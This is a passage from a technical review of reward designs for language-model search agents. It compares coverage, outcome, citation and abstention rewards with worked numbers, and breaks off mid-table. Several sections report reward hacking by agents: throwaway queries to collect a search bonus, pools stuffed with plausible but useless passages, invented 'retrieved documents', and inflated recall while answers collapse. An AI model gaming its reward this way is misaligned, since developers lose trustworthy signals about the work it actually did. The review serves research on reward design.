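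The *SIGHT* reward includes a bonus of this type:

answer reward = F1 + 0.1 if the agent searched at least once and F1 is above 0

If the agent remembers the answer perfectly, it earns 1 for answering directly and 1.1 for running a throwaway query first. The condition on F1 withholds the bonus from completely wrong answers, but not from a correct answer that follows a throwaway query. Under a coverage reward, that query earns nothing extra because it finds none of the evidence set.

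It isn't clear that the agent exploited this. Zhong and colleagues report an average EM of 37.30% for their three-billion-parameter agent, five points above Search-R1, so its searches can't all have been empty. On single-fact questions it searched 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.64 for Search-R1. Because the bonus covers only the first search, an average this close to one could mean that the agent is efficient or that it searches mostly to collect the bonus. The paper's experiments remove several other components one at a time, but not the bonus, so they can't show which explanation is right.

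R1-Searcher uses a search bonus more cautiously. In its first stage, which uses only 350 questions, the agent earns 0.5 for making at least one retrieval call and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the answer doesn't affect the reward. The second stage drops the retrieval bonus, rewards the answer by its F1 score and subtracts 2 for bad formatting. The agent therefore learns to call the tool but doesn't have much chance to exploit the bonus before it is removed. Under the break-even rule, the first stage makes sure that some rollouts search, and the second relies on s becoming larger than m.

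Song and colleagues also found that some of their models' outputs contained "retrieved documents" that the model had written without sending any query. They banned this through the format rules. A program that computes coverage from the search engine's own record avoids the problem, because invented documents don't match anything in the evidence set.

A graded bonus has the same basic defect as a flat one. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a team in which a leader assigns subtasks to searchers and a separate role writes the answer. The leader earns up to 0.9 for a correct answer and up to 0.1 for search activity, reaching the full bonus at six steps that include a search. It gets the same bonus for ordering six useless searches as for ordering six good ones.

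Developers can also reward useful retrieval without annotated evidence, by checking whether the answer contains something the tool returned. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) tests this on an agent that queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The reward checks whether an entity the tool returned appears word for word in the answer. Over 250 training steps, the share of questions the agent answered correctly using the tool rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. It then fell to zero within 50 steps in all four random seeds, as tool calls dropped from three per question to one.

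An agent can satisfy this reward's check by copying any returned entity into its answer, right or wrong. A known evidence set prevents this because the agent can't choose what counts as evidence. The experiment shows that one simpler substitute for a coverage reward failed badly, but not that a coverage reward would have remained stable in the same setting.

### Rewarding query writers

Researchers were using retrieval scores as rewards before most of the current debate about search agents. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite users' requests into better search queries. For literature searches, they based the reward on recall, the share of known relevant documents that a query retrieved, and on correct formatting. Training required no examples of good queries, because the program could run each query the model wrote and count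 the relevant documents it returned.

On searches for medical publications, the trained model's queries retrieved 65.07% of the relevant documents within the top 3,000 results. The users' original queries retrieved 10.36%, and the best earlier system, which learned by imitating reference queries, retrieved 24.68%. This is strong evidence that a recall reward can teach a model to write better queries. But a list of 3,000 results suits a systematic review much better than an agent that has to read everything it retrieves.

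DeepRetrieval's task also doesn't involve choosing between searching and answering from memory. The model writes a query and never answers the question, so it can't earn any reward by skipping the search. It can still use its memory, for example by putting a remembered name into the query. A coverage reward permits this, and probably should, because the model still has to retrieve a document that someone can check.

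### Rewarding each search

An agent that searches several times needs a rule for dividing the credit. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, reward each search for the evidence it adds. Their agent searches a store of past conversations, or any other collection, and builds a pool of evidence for a second model, called the reader. For the search at step t, the reward is

coverage after the search − coverage before it − query cost

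Suppose an evidence set has three passages and each query carries an illustrative penalty of 0.05. If the first search finds two passages, it earns 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62. A second search that finds nothing new loses 0.05, and a third that finds the remaining passage earns 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28. The total is 0.85, which is full coverage minus the penalties for three queries. Repeating a search or sending an empty query lowers the total, whereas a search bonus would have raised it or left it unchanged.

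The agent can also delete evidence from the pool, and the reward for managing the pool took several attempts to design. The first version rewarded the agent for keeping passages that resembled the annotated evidence. The agent filled the pool with passages that looked relevant but lacked the key facts, and its rewards rose while its answers got no better. The next version counted only passages that contained the annotated facts, but the agent sometimes deleted evidence it needed. The final version deducts 0.6 for each annotated fact that a deletion removes and gives a small bonus for removing passages without losing a fact.

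The formula still seems to let an agent gain reward by deleting a fact and finding it again. If a question has only one annotated fact, the agent can find it for a reward of nearly 1, delete it for a penalty of 0.6, and find it again for nearly 1. The six-turn limit in training only restricts how often the agent can do this.

When the agent stops, the reader, GPT-4.1-mini, answers from the evidence pool, and the agent earns a further reward for the quality of that answer. But the reader, too, may be able to answer an encyclopedia question from memory, even if the pool is empty. The answer reward is then a poor measure of the search, and the agent has to learn mostly from the coverage reward. This is less of a risk with a question about what a user said last month, because the reader can't have memorised the answer.

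The paper reports that its agent retrieves and answers better than a version trained only by imitation. The full reward combines coverage gains, deletion rules, answer quality and formatting, so this comparison doesn't show that coverage alone caused the improvement.

### Training a retriever that never answers

In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) remove the answer from the reward. Their agent searches a collection for up to five rounds, then returns a ranked list of up to ten passages for another model to use. The reward is based only on the list's evidence coverage. An agent that relies on memory has no passages to return and earns zero, so there is no m for searching to compete with and no α to choose. Separating search from answering also keeps a bad answer from lowering the reward for a good search. Sun and colleagues describe this problem in their own multi-role system,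 where a searcher can write a useful report and still get no credit because another role fails to use it.

In early experiments, Tsymboi and colleagues also tried rewards based on precision, the share of returned passages that belong to the evidence set, and on F1. The agent learned to search less, return few passages and stop before it had all the evidence, because both rewards can be higher for an agent that stops early. Suppose the evidence set has three passages. An agent that returns only one of them has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. An agent that returns all three among ten passages has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. Its F1 is slightly lower even though it found all the evidence. Rewarding recall gives this second agent a much higher score, and the limit of ten passages stops it from returning everything it saw.

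Tsymboi and colleagues' pipeline tests whether a model can answer each draft question from memory, and whether one search with the full question finds the evidence directly. It also removes each supporting passage in turn and drops any that the test model didn't need. About 40,000 of 67,000 draft questions passed. These checks only partly answer the objection that an evidence set records an arbitrary route, because, as Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge, a passage that one test model needed may not be necessary for every solution.

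Over about 70 steps of reinforcement learning, average recall on the training tasks rose by nine points in English, to 0.53, and by thirteen in Russian, to 0.40. The agent also searched more. Answer accuracy on separate questions, counting the best of four attempts, rose by eighteen points in English, to 0.65, and by fourteen in Russian, to 0.51, so the agent evidently didn't lose useful evidence as its recall increased.

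Across seven benchmarks, the finished agent's final lists contained 56.0% of the evidence on average, compared with 41.5% for the model it started from. It also narrowly beat GLM-5.1, the larger model whose searches it had first learned to imitate, which averaged 54.0%. Imitation and reinforcement learning both contributed to the gain. The software around the agent also encourages persistence by requiring at least five searches before the agent can move on to a new round. Tsymboi and colleagues don't compare their reward with an outcome reward in the same system, so their results show that training on coverage alone can work but don't establish that it works better.

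The design also doesn't stop whichever model writes the answer from relying on memory. That model receives the evidence but can ignore it, and the retriever's reward has no influence over that. The public demonstration of T-Search checks the answer's citations against the sources the search returned. This should catch an invented source, but a model could still cite a real source for a claim it remembered.

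## The case for rewarding the use of evidence and allowing direct answers

An agent can earn a full coverage reward and still answer from memory. Suppose it finds all three passages for the Burma question but answers "Pagan dynasty" from memory. With a reward weight of 0.25, it earns 1.25, the same as an agent that worked out the answer from the passages. This is a realistic worry because the models that *LiveBrowseComp* tracked seldom used a piece of evidence soon after finding it.

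A related objection is that searching wastes time and money when the model reliably knows the answer, and it may return a misleading passage. A coverage reward still gives the agent a higher reward for searching in these cases. People who make these objections would reward retrieval only when the agent needed the evidence and used it, and would otherwise let it answer directly.

The 2025 paper s3 objects more broadly that retrieval metrics are detached from answer quality. Its method trains a search model separately from the model that answers, and rewards the search model for how much its documents improve the other model's answers. The evidence for this objection is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, GiGPO's queries retrieved far more of the supporting documents than the outcome-trained agent's, with no gain in accuracy. In T-Search, recall and answer accuracy rose together.

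### How often agents search unnecessarily

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured over-search, where a model searches for something it could already answer correctly, and under-search, where it fails to search when it needs to. They ran the seven-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on four multi-hop question sets and split each rollout into steps. At each search step, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question without searching. By this test, Search-R1 over-searched in 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%.

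During this test the model could still see the earlier part of the rollout, including any documents it had already retrieved. Some of the unnecessary searches may have repeated earlier ones, so the figures don't measure how often memory alone would have been enough.

To estimate under-search, Wu and colleagues counted errors in the steps where the agent didn't search. The error rate was 33.98% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher, and it exceeded 72% on questions where R1-Searcher never searched. These rates probably overstate under-search, because an agent can also reason badly from good evidence. Even so, they suggest that simply discouraging searches is risky, since an agent that searches less may make more of these errors.

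All of these figures come from small models in 2025. A stronger model knows more, so it would probably need fewer of its searches.

Wu and colleagues also tried a reward based on the model's confidence in its queries, measured as the lowest probability it assigned to any token in them. A correct direct answer always earns 1, but a correct answer after searching earns 1 only if this probability is above 0.4. A model trained from scratch this way didn't learn to search effectively, so they started from a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent instead. Compared with further training on the outcome reward, average EM rose from 0.309 to 0.344. Under-search fell from 42.04% to 34.71%, but over-search only fell from 21.10% to 19.89%.

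### IKEA: a bonus for searching less

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, target wasted searches directly. They want their agent, IKEA, to recognise its knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer from memory and what it has to look up. A correct answer earns

1 + 0.6 × (1 − number of searches / 3)

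A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and nothing if it didn't. Bad formatting earns −1.

| Searches | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

This moves the break-even point in the opposite direction from a coverage reward. The average reward is 1.6m for a direct answer and 1.4s + 0.05(1 − s) for a single search, where m and s are again the chances of a correct answer from memory and after searching. If m is 0.60, training favours searching only when s is above about 0.67. If m is above 0.875, it favours the direct answer even when searching always succeeds. If m is 0, searching always earns more.

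Even a reward of 0.05 can have a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all four rollouts are wrong and two of them searched, the rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This pushes the agent towards searching as strongly as a difference between right and wrong answers would.

The mix of training questions also matters. The developers had the model answer each question several times from memory, and labelled the question easy if any answer was correct and hard otherwise. They trained on equal numbers of each, because an agent trained only on easy questions would learn to avoid searching and one trained only on hard questions would learn to search every time.

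The table averages the published results over four question sets, for models already tuned to follow instructions.

| Size | Agent | EM, easy (%) | EM, hard (%) | Searches, easy | Searches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Search-R1 | 64.1 | 27.7 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 3B | IKEA | 70.4 | 26.5 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 7B | Search-R1 | 61.8 | 28.2 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7B | IKEA | 70.3 | 29.8 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

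IKEA searched less than Search-R1 and was more accurate overall. But the smaller IKEA agent searched about once per question, on both easy and hard questions. It seems to have learned to stop after one search rather than to skip the search when it could answer from memory. The larger agent did search differently on easy and hard questions.

The reward doesn't seem to explain why IKEA is more accurate than Search-R1. The three-billion-parameter agent scored 48.41% overall with 1.07 searches per question when trained with the search-related reward terms, and 48.56% with 1.86 searches when trained without them. Both versions beat Search-R1's 45.90%, so IKEA's advantage probably came from its training questions or its prompt. The reward is still useful because it reduced searches with almost no loss in accuracy.

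Removing only the 0.05 reward for unsuccessful searching cut the average number of searches to 0.89 and average EM to 43.17%. That EM average includes a score of 0.21% on one hard subset, where the other versions scored above 20%. If 0.21% is a misprint for 21%, average EM would be about 45.8%, so removing the reward would still have lowered EM, but by less.

### Search-G1: estimating need and reliance

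A count of searches doesn't show whether a particular search was necessary or whether the agent used the results. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, published in August, try to estimate both. They start with two interventions, which are deliberate changes to what the model can use:

- They turn off the search tool and check whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, it didn't need to search.
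- They take a rollout that searched, stop just before the answer, and delete the retrieved documents while keeping the question, the queries and the reasoning. The model then answers again. If its answer changes, the original answer relied on the documents.

Running these tests on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues train two small classifiers, called readouts, to predict the results from the model's internal activations. The first uses the activations before any search to produce b, the estimated probability that the model can answer from memory. The second uses the activations at the end of the answer to produce d, the estimated probability that deleting the documents would change that answer.

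About every 25 training updates, they retrain the readouts on 300 separate questions, because the agent's knowledge and activations change as it learns. After 150 updates, a frozen version of the smaller model's memory readout did no better than chance, scoring 0.482 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The retrained version scored 0.786.

The rewards for correct answers are

after searching: 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once

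without searching: 1 + 0.5 × b

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0.05 and invalid output gets −0.1, so no wrong answer can get more than a right one. Here are the rewards for three correct rollouts on a question the model probably can't answer from memory and on one it probably can.

| Rollout | Probably unknown (b = 0.1) | Probably known (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| One search, answer relies on it (d = 0.9) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
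| One search, answer doesn't rely on it (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The agent can't earn much by searching and then answering from memory, or by looking up what it already knows. Once b exceeds about 0.55, a correct direct answer earns more than any correct answer after searching. The method needs reference answers but not an evidence set.

On Natural Questions, the smaller Search-G1 agent reached an EM of 0.453 with 2.09 searches per question, compared with 0.352 and 3.28 for Search-R1. The larger one reached 0.512 with 1.86 searches, compared with 0.417 and 3.09. But Cheng and colleagues gave their version of Search-R1 a 0.5 bonus for correct direct answers, so these results don't compare Search-G1 with pure outcome reward. Search-G1's EM was less than 0.02 higher than that of the strongest competing method at both sizes, and the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Search-G1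 agents trained on Natural Questions also had no clear advantage over Search-R1 on the other three question sets.

The deletion test gives some direct evidence on whether agents answer from memory after searching. In 1,648 (45%) of one set of 3,663 correct rollouts, the agent gave the same answer after the retrieved documents were deleted. The remaining reasoning might have contained the answer, but in a separate check, removing the reasoning as well gave the same result about 95% of the time. Many correct answers therefore didn't depend on the retrieved documents.

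But agents rarely stuck to their memory when a document contradicted it. Cheng and colleagues replaced the answer in the documents with a false one and asked the model to answer again. The smaller Search-R1 agent kept its original answer in only 4.9% of cases, and Search-G1 in 3.4%. At least in small models, redundant evidence seems to be a bigger problem than agents ignoring documents that contradict their memory.

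People also judged whether the documents supported correct answers from the smaller agents. They found full support for 73.3% of Search-G1's answers and 47.2% of Search-R1's, based on 180 answers from each. Without the reward for reliance, Search-G1's figure was 45.0%. These judgments are probably the best evidence for the method, because they didn't use either readout.

The evidence on wasted searches is weaker. On HotpotQA questions that each agent could answer from memory, the smaller Search-G1 agent searched more than once in 4.0% of rollouts, compared with 48.9% for Search-R1. It still averaged 1.06 searches on those questions, so like the smaller IKEA agent, it mostly learned to stop after one search.

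### When every claim needs a source

Supporters of coverage rewards can reasonably argue that looking up a known fact isn't wasteful when every claim must be traceable to a source. If a customer asks why a company refused a referral bonus, the agent should be able to cite the relevant rule, even if it remembers the rule perfectly.

On 600 shared questions, Search-G1 had a "grounded accuracy" of 0.360, compared with 0.355 for an agent whose reward came from GPT-5 grading the evidence. But this measure gives full credit to correct direct answers, which have no retrieved support. Without them, Search-G1 scores about 0.24 and the GPT-5-graded agent about 0.245. Search-G1 is still ahead of Search-R1, which scores about 0.185, but someone who needs sources has no reason to prefer it to the GPT-5-graded agent.

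However, the reply doesn't address the other objection to coverage rewards, because retrieving a document doesn't connect it to a claim. An agent that has to justify its answers needs a reward for supporting them with evidence. Such rewards can conflict with allowing direct answers, so the third position covers several methods with somewhat different aims.

### Rewarding support in the reasoning and the answer

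Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward reasoning that uses the retrieved evidence. Their method, VERITAS, uses the formula

0.9 × EM + 0.05 × evidence score + 0.02 × answer score

For the evidence score, a second language model checks whether the agent's reasoning takes account of the information it has just retrieved. The answer score depends only on whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning, so an agent can pass by writing a remembered answer there before giving it.

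Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter agent this way. On multi-hop questions, its average evidence score was 0.842, compared with 0.467 for Search-R1. Its average exact-match score over seven question sets was 0.434, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1 and 0.434 for a version that also rewarded formatting. They describe this as better accuracy, but accuracy seems to have stayed about the same.

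The same model supplied the evidence score during training and measured the improvement afterwards, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to score well with that model. Human judgments matched the model's on 92% of 50 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1 rollouts, before any agent had trained against the model's judgments.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, ask for citations instead. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with the names left blank. For the Burma question, these might be that person A ruled from 1171 to 1174, that person B was A's father, and that B belonged to dynasty C. The agent gets credit for a statement only if

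1. its final response names everyone and everything in the statement
2. the pages it cites support the statement
3. the statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The last condition stops an agent from collecting credit for true statements about unrelated people. Citing Narathu's page while giving the dynasty of someone else would fail it. Zhang and colleagues call these statements rubrics, and combine them with correctness as follows:

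reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of rubrics satisfied / best share in the group)

"Correct" is either 1 or 0. A wrong answer earns nothing, a correct answer with no support earns 0.7, and a correct answer with half as much support as the best in its group earns 0.85. Any suitable page can supply the support, so the agent doesn't have to follow an annotator's route. But when every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero, whereas a coverage reward would still be higher for rollouts with better evidence.

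Their main comparison is with GRPO on the outcome reward alone. On BrowseComp, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 17.9% with rubric rewards and 16.0% without them. When both agents could use twice as much text as in training, the rubric-trained agent scored 24.8% and the other scored 18.9%. The rubric-trained agents also scored higher on three other benchmarks, and at four billion parameters. In these experiments, asking for citations seems to have made the answers more accurate as well as easier to check.

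### Rewarding an agent for declining

An agent that can't find evidence can say that it doesn't know instead of searching again or guessing. But outcome reward is zero for both declining and answering wrongly, so guessing can only raise the agent's reward.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, published in July, give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward for declining. Before this training, they estimate the model's chance p of answering each question correctly, and treat anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The reward for declining starts at

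1 − p^γ

They call γ the "courage" factor, and a value of 0.2 gave the best overall balance. At that value, declining a question the model gets right half the time earns a reward of 0.13, and declining one it almost never gets right earns 0.45. With γ = 1, those rewards would be 0.5 and 0.95, making declining much more attractive. During training, the program lowers the reward if the agent declines more often than expected and raises it if the agent declines less often.

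The main comparison uses a seven-billion-parameter agent that had first learned to imitate a stronger model's searches.

| Reward for declining | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 |
| Adjustable, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

The adjustable reward lowered the agent's accuracy by 2.3 points and reduced its errors by about a third. That is a good trade wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The fixed reward reduced errors further but lost many more correct answers.

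Without the earlier imitation training, even a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions. The same rescaling that makes IKEA's 0.05 so effective probably explains this. An untrained agent is often wrong, and in a group of wrong answers, a single refusal worth 0.05 gets a large advantage.

This method also includes something close to a coverage reward. A judge model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, with a penalty for irrelevant citations. Zhang and colleagues rescale each score within the group, then give citation coverage a weight of 3 and the answer a weight of 2. A wrong answer with excellent citations can therefore outrank a right answer with poor ones, which can't happen under the Search-G1 and rubric rewards. The experiments compare rewards for declining to answer, so they don't show what the citation reward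 contributes.

### Where the three positions part

The three positions differ on whether a coverage reward improves searching. Supporters expect it to help the agent find evidence it would otherwise miss, people who reward only the answer consider it unnecessary, and people who reward the use of evidence expect many of the extra searches to be redundant. It also matters whether agents with equal coverage give similarly good answers.

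They also disagree about how to reduce hallucination. Supporters of coverage rewards expect an agent with better evidence to make fewer unsupported claims, particularly if the retrieval bonus also depends on grounding precision. Their critics would directly reward the agent for supported answers or for declining to answer. Rewarding only correct answers reduces false ones but doesn't require a source.

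The size of the coverage reward is also disputed. A reward large enough to outweigh the advantage of answering from a good memory may also favour wrong answers over correct ones. Search-G1 and the rubric method avoid this by giving their bonuses only to correct answers, and outcome reward avoids it because it has no bonus.

Finally, the rewards differ in what they count as evidence. A coverage reward depends on recognising the annotated evidence, so a strict matching rule can deny credit for an equally good source. Rewards for using evidence often replace that rule with a language model or a trained classifier, which can also make mistakes. An outcome reward doesn't assess evidence, so it doesn't have this problem.

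## Whether coverage rewards change how agents search

A coverage reward might lead an agent to skip fewer searches, or to write better queries and so find more evidence when it does search. Skipping fewer searches directly reduces answers from memory, but better queries may not. Queries have room to improve, since Zhao and colleagues found that outcome training made individual queries slightly worse at retrieving supporting documents. Two question-answering studies compared agents trained with and without a retrieval reward, measuring their searches as well as their answers.

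### Three kinds of faulty search

Wang and colleagues began by training agents on answer EM alone. They used the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, and tested them on seven question sets. They then sorted the test rollouts by three faults:

- no search, where the agent answers without using the search tool
- duplicate queries, where it sends the same query more than once
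- invalid searches, where it writes a broken search call or a meaningless query, such as a blank space.

At least one fault appeared in 23.36% of the smaller agent's rollouts. The retrieved text contained a reference answer in 43.23% of those rollouts and 64.48% of the rest. For the larger agent, it contained one in 37.43% of the rollouts with a fault and 67.92% of those without.

Some of this difference follows by definition, because an agent that doesn't search retrieves nothing. Hard questions may explain some of the rest. An agent often repeats a query because its first attempt failed, so repeated queries can result from poor retrieval as well as cause it.

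The 23.36% combines all three faults, so it doesn't show how often the agent skipped its search. The recall figures do set a limit, though. A rollout with no search has a recall of zero, and 43.23% of the faulty rollouts did retrieve an answer, so at most 56.77% of them can have had no search. As a share of all rollouts, that is

0.2336 × 0.5677 = 0.133

At most 13.3% of the smaller agent's rollouts therefore skipped the search. The true figure is probably lower, because some rollouts with duplicate or invalid queries will also have missed the answer. For the larger agent, faulty rollouts made up 19.58% of retrieval failures. Together with its recall figures, this implies that about 11% of its rollouts were faulty and at most 7% skipped the search.

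So these agents searched in the great majority of rollouts without any reward for retrieval. The blog post *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes. When the engine returned random passages, every model stopped searching within about 150 training steps. Jin and colleagues also saw searching stop with random passages. When the engine returned nothing, agents trained with PPO searched more, reaching three or four searches, so useless searches alone don't seem to deter agents from searching.

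Treating every skipped search as a fault is a problem. Wang and colleagues define the fault as skipping a search when the question requires outside information, but they describe no test of whether the model already had the answer. People who want agents to answer directly when they can would call some of these rollouts efficient.

### Training the search before the answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA ("Decoupling Search-and-Answering"), trains the agent in two stages. In the recall stage, the reward is 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. In the answer stage, the reward is EM alone.

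The recall reward, like the retrieval bonus in Jin and colleagues' follow-up, depends on finding the answer, not the rest of the chain. An irrelevant passage containing the words "Pagan dynasty" would earn the full reward.

The recall stage gives the agent a strong reason to search, since an answer from memory gets no reward. That reason disappears in the answer stage, when an answer from memory again gets as much reward as a researched one. Under the break-even rule, the agent will keep searching only if the recall stage has made searching accurate enough to compete with answering from memory.

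Here are the results for the three-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | Faulty rollouts (%) | Recall (%) | EM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.36 | 59.50 | 36.00 |
| DeSA, after the recall stage | 14.60 | 62.55 | 29.2 |
| DeSA, after the answer stage | 6.96 | 64.50 | 40.33 |

The agent's searching improved in both stages. Almost half of the fall in faulty rollouts came during the answer stage, when the agent earned no reward for retrieval. This suggests that an outcome reward can improve an agent's searching once it already searches reasonably well, which supports part of Jin and colleagues' argument for rewarding only the answer. But an agent trained on the outcome reward from the start ended up with more faults and lower recall.

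The share of faulty rollouts fell by 16.4 percentage points. At most 13.3% of rollouts had no search to begin with, so at least three points of the fall must have come from fewer duplicate or invalid queries. Skipped searches may not have fallen at all, since the totals would be the same if 5% of rollouts had no search both before and after.

A low fault rate doesn't guarantee good searching. In one variant, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the recall reward of any rollout with a fault. After the recall stage, 5.09% of rollouts were faulty, compared with 14.60% without the penalty. But recall fell behind after about 40 training steps, and the agent's final average exact match (EM) was 0.347, compared with 0.363 without the penalty. The penalty may have made the agent too cautious about trying another query. Another variant, which rewarded the share of retrieved documents that contained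 the answer, reached an average EM of 0.354.

### One stage or two

Adding the two rewards together would be simpler than training in two stages. Wang and colleagues tried this with equal weights:

reward = 0.5 × recall + 0.5 × EM

With the mixed reward, the smaller agent's average exact match (EM) was 0.350, about halfway between outcome-only training at 0.336 and DeSA at 0.363. One proposed explanation is that the mixed reward creates confusing pressures. With equal weights, for instance, a correct answer from memory and a wrong answer after a successful search both earn 0.5.

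About 60% of DeSA's average gain on the smaller model comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where EM rose from 0.232 to 0.347. On Natural Questions, the outcome-only agent did best, scoring 0.397 against 0.386 for the mixed reward and 0.375 for DeSA. DeSA's gain on the seven-billion-parameter model is smaller but more convincing. The average rose from 0.396 to 0.418, and scores improved on six of the seven sets.

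These averages differ from the EM percentages for the same model in the table above, which come from a chart in the paper. The averages of 0.336 and 0.363 give each question set equal weight. The chart's 36.00% and 40.33% seem to give each question equal weight, so large sets count for more. That would explain why the chart's scores are higher, but probably not why the gain grows from 2.7 points to 4.3. Only 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle improved by more than 4.3 points, and Bamboogle has too few questions to affect the chart's average much. For the overall gain to reach 4.3 points, 2WikiMultiHopQA, which gained 5.3, would have to supply about two-thirds of all the questions. The chart's outcome-only agent may therefore come from a separate training run.

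The EM figures contain another inconsistency. The outcome-only agent scored 19.78% on faulty rollouts and 52.04% on the others, which gives a weighted average of 44.5%, well above the reported 36.00%. The same calculation for recall gives 59.5%, as reported. The improvement in retrieval is therefore easier to trust than the size of the improvement in answers.

### When recall rises and answers collapse

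In a longer recall-only stage, EM peaked at about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept rising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had begun to exploit the recall reward at the expense of correct answers.

This is unsurprising under GRPO. If a search finds the answer but the model then writes something wrong, the recall reward reinforces the wrong answer along with the search, and nothing in the recall stage counteracts this. T-Search also trained an agent on evidence alone, but another model writes the answer, so the agent doesn't need to preserve any answering ability.

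Wang and colleagues deal with the collapse by switching to the answer stage just before EM falls. When they switched after 100 or 200 steps instead, the agent needed much more training to recover, and training was less stable. A developer who uses a recall stage therefore has to monitor answers throughout it, even though they don't affect the reward.

Answer scores can also hide a collapse in reasoning. In the outcome-only runs in *search r1 does the model actually learn to search*, the written reasoning degenerated into rows of broken markers before the test score dropped accordingly. Some answers stayed correct in the meantime because the search results contained them or the model had memorised them.

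Xu and colleagues later used a language model to check whether the published DeSA agents' reasoning took account of the latest search results, as for the evidence score in VERITAS, and whether each query followed from the reasoning before it. These are the scores on Natural Questions.

| Agent | EM | Reasoning follows results | Query follows reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 | 0.182 | 0.705 |
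| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 | 0.255 | 0.627 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.935 |
| Search-R1, 7B, with format reward | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.906 |

DeSA's low scores for following the results are weak evidence against the recall reward, because the Search-R1 agent with a format reward scored about the same without any reward for recall. Some agents may write less about what they have read. The weaker connection between DeSA's reasoning and its queries is more convincing evidence, because both Search-R1 agents did much better on that check. But the recall reward may not be the cause, since the two Search-R1 agents started from a base model and trained with PPO, while DeSA started from instruction-tuned models and used GRPO. The scores do undermine the assumption that an agent with better recall must be reasoning from what it retrieved.

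### Three ways to score what a search finds

The Burma question comes from a study with a proper evidence set. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, on 14,000 questions that they built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, an open database of facts. They joined facts into chains and other structures, and kept a record of the sub-questions, the passages that answer them and which sub-questions depend on others. This let them compare three retrieval signals on the same questions:

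- Coverage is q, with sub-questions as the items.
- Coverage with dependencies also requires evidence for every earlier sub-question that a sub-question depends on.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains a reference answer, and 0 until then, much like DeSA's recall reward.

Each search earns only what it adds to the rollout's previous best score, so finding the same passage twice earns nothing. In the recorded Burma rollout, the first search found the passages about the monarch and the dynasty but not the one naming the monarch's father. A second search that found the missing passage would earn only the increase over the first search's score.

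| Signal | Earned by the first search | Earned by the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |

With dependencies, the passage about the dynasty earns no credit at first, because the agent has no evidence that Narathu was the father. Once the agent finds the father's name, it gets credit for both passages together. The total is the same under either kind of coverage, but the credit goes to different searches. Under answer match, the second search appears to add nothing, even though it supplies the link that justifies the answer.

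Cases like this are uncommon. Huang and colleagues checked 7,680 training rollouts, and the two kinds of coverage ever differed in only 310 (4%). In 21 of those, a later search released credit for evidence the agent already had.

### Crediting the rollout or the search

Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of using each signal in training. The simpler one, whole-rollout credit, adds the signal to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.25, so everything the model wrote in the rollout gets the same credit.

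Per-search credit leaves the outcome advantage alone and adds a separate term to the text of each query. The program compares what the first searches in a group found, then does the same for the second searches, and so on. It standardises the gains at each step, so a search that found more than the others gets positive credit and one that found less gets negative credit. For the text of a query,

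advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × standardised gain × (length of the search call / length of the query)

The length ratio corrects for the extra formatting around the query.

The four imagined rollouts from the introduction show how the methods differ. The table below uses coverage as the signal and EM as the outcome reward, although the experiments used F1. It assumes that each agent found all its evidence on its first search and that the length ratio is 1. The advantages use the sample standard deviation, as in the study.

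| Rollout | Outcome only | Whole-rollout credit | Per-search credit (query text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: searches, q = 0.67, correct | +0.87 | +1.01 | +1.15 |
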